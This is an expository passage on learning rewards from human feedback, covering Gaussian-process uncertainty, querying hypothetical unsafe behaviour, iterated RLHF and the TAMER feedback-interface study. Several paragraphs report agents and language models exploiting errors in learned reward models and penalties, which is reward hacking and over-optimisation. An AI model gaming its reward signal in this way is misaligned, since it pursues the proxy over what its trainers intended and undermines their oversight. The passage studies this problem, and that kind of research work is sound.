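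An agent that enters a cell only when the prediction exceeds its standard deviation would ask for help before entering cell 60. If the trainer then says "−1", the predictions become 0.83 at cell 50 and −0.83 at cell 60. The trainer doesn't have to alternate between the two cells, because a Gaussian process fits all the judgements together.

The computing time for the standard method grows with the cube of the number of judgements, which is manageable for the few hundred that a person typically gives. Choosing the kernel is harder. On raw images, nearly every state is far from every other, so the agent would be uncertain almost everywhere, and the designer needs an encoder first. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance also depends only on where the person gave judgements, not on what those judgements were. If the person's opinion changes faster across states than the kernel assumes,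 the agent will be too confident. The kernel also assigns zero distance to two aliased states, even if they need different judgements.

Penalising the agent for leaving familiar states can make its performance worse. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish states in the training clips from states that the agent visited, and subtracted from the reward a penalty based on the network's output. Performance got even worse, because the agent now also exploited errors in the penalty.

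### Asking where coverage is thin

Uncertainty can also guide new questions. Active querying normally chooses among states the agent has already visited, which leaves out dangers it hasn't yet encountered. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) has people judge invented behaviour, including unsafe behaviour that the agent never carries out. The reward model learned about a trap this way, and the agent later avoided it. When people judged only behaviour from a random or reward-seeking agent, they rarely saw unsafe states, so the reward model couldn't reliably tell these from neutral or good ones. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) applies a related idea to language. It steers text generation towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, then trains the reward model on them, which made it more robust to such responses.

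Another approach is to collect new judgements on what the agent does as training changes its behaviour. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this four times with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers and up to 1,000 comparisons per round. After the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive, even when the learned reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons. The improvement therefore came partly from comparisons that covered what the language model had recently learned to write, and not only from having more data.

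Using the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also safest, because a model that had already learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover.

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons over 50 rounds, but their agents still performed badly. This may be because the researchers kept training the same reward model and the same agent, so what these had learned in the early rounds could persist.

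Spreading feedback widely doesn't necessarily help an agent most. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), 51 volunteers trained Tetris agents through one of three interfaces. The basic one showed only the game. Another added a graph of the agent's uncertainty, based on the distance from the current state to the three nearest states with feedback. The third added a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

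| Interface | Feedback compared with basic interface | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty graph | 390% more | 645.1 |
| Performance graph | 165% more | 1,241.8 |

Trainers who saw the performance graph concentrated their feedback on similar states, mostly boards with a fairly level stack. Those who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of states, including many boards with a tall middle and low sides, which Li and colleagues thought were of little use for learning. Within the uncertainty group, trainers whose feedback was more concentrated had better agents.

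The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that concentrated feedback is better. It does show that an interface can change which states people judge, and that nearly five times as much feedback doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. Li and colleagues suggest that people tried to improve whatever the graph measured. A system that requests feedback on unfamiliar states should therefore also consider how likely the agent is to reach them and how serious a mistake there would be.

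### Judgements that have gone out of date

Judgements can go out of date because feedback depends on the agent's current policy or because the person changes their mind. In a table, an outdated judgement misleads the agent in one state. In the corridor with four tilings, it affects up to 35 cells, most of which the trainer may never have judged. But a new judgement spreads just as far, so it can correct many of those cells at once.

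Replay makes the problem worse. Suppose the store contains five old "+1" judgements for a cell that the trainer now considers bad. If the agent gives all judgements equal weight, the prediction is still 0.67 after one "−1" and turns negative only after the sixth. If each new judgement multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.8, the prediction turns negative after the third "−1". But discounting everything by age also weakens sound judgements about rare situations, which the trainer may have had no reason to repeat. It is safer to discount an old judgement only when newer ones from similar states contradict it.

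Wolf and colleagues succeeded with pooled data, but their simulated labeller had the same standards in every round, so their result doesn't show how long to keep judgements from people. A designer can check whether a trainer's standards have changed by occasionally asking them to judge a few earlier scenes again. If the trainer's answers have changed mainly in one kind of situation, the agent should drop the old judgements for that situation and keep the rest. If the trainer has only become stricter, the agent can keep old comparisons but not old scores.
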